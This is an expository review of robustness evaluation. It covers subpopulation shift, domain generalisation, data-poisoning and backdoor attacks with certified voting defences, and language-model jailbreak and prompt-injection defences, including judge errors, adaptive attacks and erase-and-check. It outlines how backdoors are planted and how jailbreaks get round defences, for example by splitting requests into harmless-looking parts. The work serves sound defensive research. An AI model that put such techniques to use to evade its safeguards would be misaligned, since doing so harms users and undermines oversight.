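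Labelling groups takes a lot of work, and sometimes nobody knows what the groups are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well. This needs only the ordinary class labels. They also separated four ways in which groups can cause trouble:

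- Spurious correlation: an attribute such as the background predicts the class in training but not in testing.
- Attribute imbalance: some backgrounds are rare in training.
- Class imbalance: some classes are rare.
- Attribute generalisation: some backgrounds never appear in training.

Existing methods helped with some of these problems but not others. Waterbirds combines the first three, so a high score on it doesn't show which of them a method solved. Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the model's predictions of some class are wrong. A table that reports only worst-group accuracy would not show this.

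Large pretrained models can still perform much worse on some groups than on others. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) shows this with simulated data containing four groups, two of which supplied 90% of the training examples. TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, averaged about 66% accuracy across the groups but only about 31% on the worst. Kim and colleagues estimated the groups by clustering and applied group DRO to 0.016% of the model's parameters. On five real benchmarks, this gave higher average worst-group accuracy than the other methods they tested that did not use true group labels.

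### DomainBed and the choice of model

Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of known groups. It offers no guarantee for data unlike any of them, such as sketches when the training set has only photographs, paintings and cartoons. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation. They train a model on several domains and test it on a new one.

By 2020, researchers had claimed that dozens of methods beat standard training at generalizing to new domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested eight of them against a standard learner in one program, DomainBed. The study used seven image datasets and gave each method 20 random configurations for each test domain. The entire study was repeated three times with new random choices, and 45,900 networks were trained in total.

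The standard learner beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, which has the four styles just mentioned, it averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. That comparison favoured the standard learner, which used a 50-layer network and strong data augmentation, while most earlier work on PACS had used 18 layers. In the comparison under equal conditions, which is better evidence, no method's average was more than one point above the standard learner's, whichever way they selected the models. Group DRO, with domains as its groups, was between 0.5 and 2 points behind the standard learner.

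Selecting a model is difficult here because validation data from the test domain is exactly what the researcher is supposed not to have. DomainBed includes three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold out some examples from every training domain and choose the model that does best on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave one domain out.** For each configuration, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and score each model on the domain it missed. Choose the configuration with the best average and retrain it on all the training domains. This assumes that the new domain will differ from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other.
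- **Oracle.** Choose the model that does best on held-out examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only 20 looks at this data, one per configuration, and don't consider the result a valid benchmark score.

Colored MNIST shows how much depends on the rule. Its digits are coloured, and the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for such cases. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. These are the accuracies in percent:

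| Selection rule | Standard, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Standard, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM shows no advantage over the standard learner when settings are chosen by training-domain validation, but it leads by 11.7 points when they are chosen with the oracle. The random search evidently included IRM configurations that worked, but training-domain validation did not select them because colour was still a helpful clue in the validation images. If a paper chose IRM's settings with the oracle and the standard learner's by training-domain validation, IRM's lead would be 18.2 points. With oracle selection, IRM has a small average lead across all seven datasets, but this comes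 entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six, it trails by 1.8 points on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. This is sound because anyone using the method must choose a model without seeing the test domain. They don't claim that the eight methods can never beat standard training. A method may do much better if its assumption about the domains is correct, but the training data cannot show whether it is.

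### Small changes in the shift, large changes in rank

Most of these datasets have a fixed distance between training and test domains. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the distance by adding noise to MNIST digits at ten levels. They trained a standard learner and more than 20 alternatives on clean digits and digits with the lowest level of noise. The table shows three of the methods, using each method's three best models at noise level 4.

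| Method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

On the small network, CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than ten points behind at level 6. On the larger network, both do much worse than the standard learner. Digits with artificial noise are a simple test, but Li and colleagues saw similar reversals as the shift increased on CIFAR-10 images altered to look poorly lit. A curve over several degrees of shift is as useful here as a curve over ε is for adversarial examples.

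The strength of the pretrained network also affects how much recent methods help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proposes giving the classifier information about the domain, and compares this on PACS with a standard learner trained on pooled data from all the domains. The gains shrank as the pretrained network grew, and were marginal or absent for the largest networks. A paper that tested only medium-sized networks would overstate the benefit for readers who can use a large one.

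### Copied scores

DomainBed made fair comparison easier, and later benchmarks adopted its approach. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed's result as the direct motivation for a similar study of models that combine several kinds of input. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) still lists differences in preprocessing, architecture, tuning and checkpoint selection as obstacles to fair comparison in that field.

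But a shared benchmark also lets researchers copy published scores. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) takes some rivals' scores from a common benchmark and others from the original papers, and reruns a few methods. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs from different places, the copied scores are 56.4% for the IB-ERM method and 46.1% for the standard learner. In the rerun they are 50.3% and 49.0%, so IB-ERM's lead falls from 10.3 points to 1.3, hardly more than the reported uncertainty.

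A different selection rule could produce a discrepancy of that size. In DomainBed, switching from training-domain validation to the oracle raised the standard learner's accuracy on the same dataset from 47.2% to 52.7%. Printing copied and rerun scores side by side is good practice because it lets readers see the problem. Ranking methods only by the rerun scores would be better still.

### Poisoning attacks under common rules

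In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training set but not the training program. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch. A triggerless attack makes the model misclassify one particular image, which the attacker doesn't need to alter.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the original tests of four attacks, then tested those four and two newer ones under common rules. The attacker could change each poisoned image by at most 8/255 per colour value. For networks trained from scratch, the attacker could poison 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 250 TinyImageNet images. The table gives success rates in percent.

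| Attack | Original test, recreated | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 2.33 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | 26 | 32 |

The drop is partly due to a harder task. Three of the four older attacks were designed for networks that the victim had already trained and was only adjusting. In the benchmark's version of that easier setting, with an attacker who knew the network, those three succeeded 10% to 33% of the time on CIFAR-10, still far below the original results.

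Schwarzschild and colleagues traced much of the difference to unrealistic details of the original tests. Adding random crops and flips to the victim's training, as is routine, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. The attacks were also supposed to be inconspicuous, but some poisoned images were so distorted that a person would have noticed them.

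A standard learner with ordinary data augmentation is therefore the right baseline for a poisoning defence. If researchers left out augmentation, they could credit their defence with protection the victim would have had anyway. In the from-scratch CIFAR-10 test, a defence could reduce the success rate of feature collision by at most 1.33 points. But the low rates don't show that training from scratch is safe, since Witches' Brew succeeded about ten times as often as the best older attack.

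The benchmark also casts doubt on the usual practice of setting the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed without a consistent trend, and the feature collision and convex polytope attacks swapped places in the ranking. Fair comparisons therefore need the same number of poisoned examples and the same dataset size, not just the same ratio. Each trial requires retraining a network, so most of the tests used 100 trials, which leaves a success rate near 50% uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

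### Certificates from a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to prove that a limited amount of poison cannot change a prediction.

1. Divide the training examples into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each example by its own content alone.
2. Train one network on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
3. Let the k networks vote on each test image.

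Adding or deleting a training example changes one part, so it can change only one network and one vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If class c wins with n_c votes, the prediction is safe against any

$$\rho=\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions. The indicator 𝟙 adds one vote for rivals with a lower class number, because they win ties.

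With seven networks and a vote of five to two, ρ is 1, because one poisoned example can only narrow the vote to four to three, but two can reverse it to three to four. With 50 networks and a vote of 30 to 11, ρ is 9. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may be assigned to a different part. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four altered examples.

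The proof assumes that one poisoned example can make a network give any answer the attacker wants. It holds for every poisoning attack within the budget and, unlike randomised smoothing, has no chance of error from sampling. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger alone doesn't make the clean model give a wrong answer.

More parts allow larger leads, but each network learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got these results:

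| Parts | Clean accuracy (%) | Changes withstood by at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.52 | None, since under half are correct even without poison |

For comparison, the wide standard network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy, though it was also a larger and more modern design. The guarantee is much stronger against a weaker attacker. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every network can learn visual features from the whole training set without labels. In this setting, with 1,000 parts, clean accuracy was 89.02%, and the guarantee held for half the test images even with 392 changed labels.

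*Run-Off Election* (2023) enlarges the certificates by adding a second round of voting between the two leading classes. A comparison of partitioning methods should therefore use the same voting rule for each, just as a comparison of certified networks should use the same verifier.

### The guarantee and the known attacks

These certificates are much smaller than the budgets of known attacks. The 500 altered images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark count as 1,000 changes, while splitting the training data into 50 parts can certify at most 25. The proof therefore does not show whether the vote would withstand the Witches' Brew attack.

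In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured both sides of this gap on 1.28 million ImageNet images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Their backdoor attack put a black square on some training images and relabelled them as the attacker's chosen class. The attack succeeds when the model assigns a test image with the square to that class.

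| Networks | Clean accuracy (%) | Largest possible certificate (changes) | Attack success, 32 poisoned images (%) | Attack success, 128 poisoned images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53 | 0 | 70.27 | 95.04 |
| 3 | 35.92 | 1 | 54.20 | 90.78 |
| 7 | 25.96 | 3 | 47.36 | 89.70 |
| 16 | 18.29 | 8 | 22.51 | 83.50 |

The vote of 16 networks gives some protection against 32 poisoned images, or 64 changes, although its certificates cover at most eight changes. One poisoned image is rarely enough to control a network. Dividing the data also leaves each network with about two of the 32 images. Their share of the data stays the same, but a backdoor needs a certain number of examples to take hold. With a single-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 67.36% of the time on the single network and 0.35% of the time on the vote of 16.

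This protection may fail against an attacker who can predict the hash function and concentrate the poison in just over half of the parts. Wang and Feizi's results don't cover this case because they poisoned images at random.

With three networks, clean accuracy already falls by 16.6 points, in exchange for a guarantee against at most one inserted or deleted picture out of 1.28 million. Some of the loss may come from network size, because Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as their number grew. Clean accuracy also has to appear beside an attack's success rate, since an attack would have a success rate of zero against a model that always gave the same wrong answer. For this task, few users would give up so much accuracy for such a small guarantee. The trade-off is much better on MNIST, where Levine and Feizi used 1,200 parts and kept 95.85% clean accuracy, and half the test digits withstood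 448 changes.

### Which rules carry over

Equal tuning, rerunning competing methods and reporting a curve over budgets matter as much here as they do for adversarial examples. For poisoning, attacks still give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates a lower bound, and researchers still have to adapt attacks to the defence. But these bounds apply to a whole training procedure, because every poisoned dataset produces a different network, so publishing one set of weights isn't enough to show how robust the procedure is.

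Certified accuracy against poisoning is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned dataset for each test image, but a real attacker must use one dataset for all of them. Accuracy under the worst single dataset can therefore be higher than certified accuracy, even if every certificate is exact. This gap doesn't arise when the attacker edits test images, because each image can be changed separately.

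Comparing learners under natural shift with known groups doesn't require attacks or proofs, but every learner, including the standard one, should have the same information about the test conditions. Group labels and validation images from the test domain can help more than a new training method. The standard learner is a contender for the best accuracy here, so it needs tuning for worst-group or new-domain accuracy like any other method.

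## Comparing defences for language models

An attacker tries to make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the picture slightly. With language models, the attacker is often the user, who wants an answer that the model is supposed to refuse. Researchers call a prompt that gets such an answer a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, to make the model act against the user's interests.

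Comparing defences against these attacks is harder, partly because no perturbation budget applies. An image attack needs a budget because a large enough change alters the correct label. But instructions for building a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so any prompt counts as a legitimate attack.

Checking the result is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. A program can compare a classifier's label with the correct one, but a person or another model has to judge whether a page of text is harmful. A language model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, whereas a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on most images.

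### Is the field making progress?

In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025, published at the ICML conference in 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial problems with large language models (LLMs) are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems researchers have still not solved.

They argue that the missing budget is not the only problem of definition. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness, and no agreed rule excludes such cases. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. Against an image classifier, that attack would be trivial, since anyone can train a network to be wrong.

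Defences are harder to compare for language models because text consists of discrete symbols, so an attack cannot move towards a harmful answer in tiny steps as PGD does. People still find stronger attacks than programs do, so evaluators have no equivalent of AutoAttack that gets reasonably close to the worst case. It is also hard to prove that a defence works, because a proof needs a formal statement of what the attacker may do and what counts as failure.

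Rando and colleagues point out that companies update their models without notice, so two teams may test different systems under the same name. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can also score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument. One is that the field has turned from toy problems to real security, and that the added difficulty is unavoidable. They agree that demonstrating real vulnerabilities is useful, but think that scientific progress needs narrow problems with formal definitions. Another reply is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. This is a good answer for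 knowledge that people can assemble from parts, but it is weaker for some prompt injections, where a program can check whether the model sent the forbidden email.

Others argue that layers of filters, partly kept secret, may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but object that outsiders cannot test them properly. They also respond to the claim that newer models are plainly harder to attack, saying that average cases have improved but most models still fail under a determined attack.

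The paper's title claims more than its argument supports. Poor measurements make progress hard to see, but they don't show that there has been none. Fewer failures in average cases also benefit users whose attackers are not very determined. The argument does show that a table of attack results cannot establish which of two models is safer in the worst case.

### Attack success and the judge's errors

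The usual replacement for attacked accuracy is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. In most studies a language model or a trained classifier decides which answers are harmful. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. For any set of answers,

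$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged about 117 answers for every 100 that people called harmful. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94 but recalls between 0.06 and 0.65. The one with the lowest recall flagged only six or seven answers for every 100 harmful ones. Two papers using different judges could therefore report success rates that differ by a factor of more than 15 for the same answers.

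These errors also mean that the ordering of measures for images no longer holds for language models. When a judge flags harmless answers, a model can look less safe than it is, so the share of requests on which it withstands the attacks is no longer an upper bound on its true robustness.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They kept only the answers that a judge called StrongREJECT flagged as harmful. People then rated these answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

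The paper lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which are reversed for those counts. The counts fit its remark that higher ratings were rarer. If the counts are right, people found only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful. This shows that judges can severely inflate success rates, but it isn't a general measure of the inflation, because it depends on the mixture of attacks and models in the sample.

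On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, four other judges did only slightly better on average. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to unmodified requests and on 58% of another's. Such differences matter when comparing defences, because a defence that changes a model's writing style may change the judge's error rate without changing how much harm the model does.

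The judges performed near chance on a hard selection of answers. StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the judges would probably do better on a model's unfiltered answers. All four judges date from 2024, and a current model might also do better. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

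False alarms do the most damage when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If an attack samples N answers to a request and counts as successful when the judge flags any of them, the chance of a false success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of failed answers as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 63% for 1,000 answers and more than 99.99% for 10,000. In the audit, the Best-of-N attack, which samples up to 10,000 answers per request, had the highest success rate in one comparison. After the researchers corrected for the judge's precision, it had the lowest.

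That correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. Gao recommends it too, along with publishing the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled answers and testing whether an attacker can fool the judge. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed, so with a recall of 0.06, the corrected rate would be only 6% of the true rate.

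Precision also changes with the share of harmful answers. Suppose a judge flags 97% of harmful answers and 19% of harmless ones. If half the answers are harmful, its precision is about 84%. Now suppose a good defence leaves only two harmful answers in 100. The judge flags about 21, and its precision is 9%. Multiplying 21% by the old precision gives 17%, still more than eight times the true rate. A better estimate is

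$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{r-f}$$

where r is the judge's recall and f is the share of harmless answers it flags. In the example, this gives (0.206 − 0.19)/(0.97 − 0.19), or 2%. Estimating r and f requires people to label some answers that the judge did not flag, which the audit skipped to save effort. Evaluators should label a sample for every model in the comparison, since the error rates may differ between models.

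### Useful answers and wrongful refusals

Clean accuracy also needs a replacement. Language models do many different tasks, so no single test set measures whether a defence has preserved their abilities. At a minimum, an evaluator needs to take a set of harmless requests and measure what share the model refuses and what share it answers usefully. The two shares may not add up to 100%, because an answer can be evasive or wrong without being a refusal. The numbers below are invented.

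| Model | Harmful answers per 100 attacked requests | Refusals per 100 harmless requests | Useful answers per 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 2 | 90 |
| Defence A | 10 | 5 | 86 |
| Defence B | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Ranking by attack success alone puts the useless model first and defence B ahead of defence A. B gives four fewer harmful answers than A but wrongly refuses 25 more requests, and A might give as few harmful answers as B if its developers made its filter stricter. As with clean accuracy for classifiers, the defences should be compared at several settings, or at the same rate of wrongful refusals.

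The choice of harmless requests strongly affects the result. Hardly any defence will refuse a question about the history of Halloween. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is a better test, because it is harmless but resembles a harmful request. A defence that reacts to alarming words will refuse it, and a test set without such questions would not reveal that fault.

### Fixed prompt sets

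Many studies test defences on a published list of jailbreak prompts. The list is easy to reuse and gives every model the same test, but the attacks don't adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but in the re-test the rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve.

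Against two of the defences, one benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded more than 95% of the time. Fixed lists contain prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers can train against these prompts or write filters for them, so a low success rate may mean only that the defence recognises old attacks. A standard model without this training looks worse on the list, even if a new attack would defeat both models equally easily.

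A fixed list is still useful as a first test, because a defence that fails it needs no further study. Passing it is weak evidence of robustness, since many image defences failed once someone adapted the attack. Nasr and colleagues write that language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, also wrote the position paper with Rando and Zhang, so the two papers are not independent opinions. The re-test by Nasr and colleagues does, however, add measurements to the argument.

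Nasr and colleagues warn against using their re-test to rank the twelve defences. They mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, so the benchmarks differed, and they chose for each defence the attack they expected to work best. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. A defence that fell after a long search may be more useful than one that fell at once, but the attack success rates do not distinguish the two.

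Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable set-ups add noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

### Adversarial training at matched attack compute

Giving a language model a task with known answers removes the need for the judge. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned two families of language models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The ordinary models trained for three passes over 20,000 examples of a task.

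The main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text. It succeeds if the model was right about the original text but is wrong about the altered text. To make the robust models, Howe and colleagues continued training in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

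One study of Pythia models matched the attacker's compute by expressing it as a share of the compute used in each model's original training. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of that compute succeeded against the ordinary models 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Since the models classified at least 98% of clean emails correctly, this corresponds to an accuracy under attack of roughly 49% before adversarial training and more than 88% after.

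The robust models used more total compute than the standard ones because they got their extra rounds on top of ordinary training. The difference is tiny compared with pretraining. Pythia was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that compute would cover only three million of them. To be complete, the comparison needs a standard model that received the same extra compute on clean examples. This extra training seems unlikely to close a gap of 40 points, but Howe and colleagues could have tested it with little extra compute.

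The protection depended on the threat model. Models trained against attacks that add a string to the end of the text also resisted a weaker attack of the same kind. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, but small models kept much less. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest ordinary Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds of adversarial training, but they used more compute overall because each round required more.

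More compute also helped attackers more than defenders. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the compute to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Extrapolating from one defence and a few attacks, Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

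Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models that write answers, using GPT-4o as the judge. Larger models were more robust, but they had also received safety training from their developer, so size may not be the cause. The attack success rate counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack. The smallest model refused 55.6% of the harmful requests and the largest 98.1%. If an attack succeeded on 20% of the requests each model had refused, the smallest would still refuse 44% of all the harmful requests and the largest 78%. Someone choosing a model needs these totals as well as the success rate.

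### Erase-and-check: a certificate for prompts

A certificate can cover only a limited set of attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker starts with a plainly harmful request and only adds tokens to it. Its defence, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. One version covers attackers who can add up to d tokens at the end of the request.

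1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens and the attacker adds six. The sixth deletion restores the original request exactly. If the filter recognises that request, the defence must refuse the altered prompt, whatever the six tokens were. In symbols, for a harmful request P and any added string α of at most d tokens,

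$$\Pr[\text{defence refuses } P+\alpha]\ \ge\ \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, and computing it requires no attacks. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. With only 120 requests, the true miss rate on similar ones could still be about 2.5%.

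Refusing a prompt when any one version is flagged is stricter than the majority vote in randomised smoothing. This suits the problem because an attacker wants a harmful prompt to look safe and has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. But every additional check is another chance to refuse a harmless prompt. A filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the certificate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

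With d = 20, the defence accepted 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the published examples, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie, are easy to recognise as harmless. When attacks are rare, wrongly refusing even 3% of harmless prompts can mean that most refusals are mistakes. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a defence with the Llama 2 figures refuses at least 92 of them and about 3,000 harmless ones.

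The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If they can only go at the end of the prompt, d = 20 takes at most 21 checks. If they can form a block anywhere, the number of checks grows with the prompt length times d. If they can be scattered, the defence has to try every set of up to d deletions. For six scattered tokens, this takes 6,476 checks on a 14-token prompt and about 4.6 million on a 40-token prompt. The DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens on a high-end graphics card, even though the test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some deletions, but these have no guarantee.

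SmoothLLM, another defence with a certificate, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that attack success falls gradually as more characters change, so the original guarantee rarely holds in practice. The paper derives a new guarantee from a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. An evaluator has to estimate ε from known attacks, so a new attack that survives more changes could invalidate the new guarantee.

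Neither certificate guarantees much against rewording. Erase-and-check works because deleting the right tokens leaves the original harmful request, word for word. If a user rewords the request and the filter doesn't recognise the new version as harmful, deleting tokens may not produce a version that it does. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested fluent prompts with no removable ending. They measured an average attack success rate of 13.16% with erase-and-check, whatever share of the prompt it could erase, and 13.33% with no defence. Certifying against rewording would require a formal definition of every way to ask for the same thing, which nobody has.
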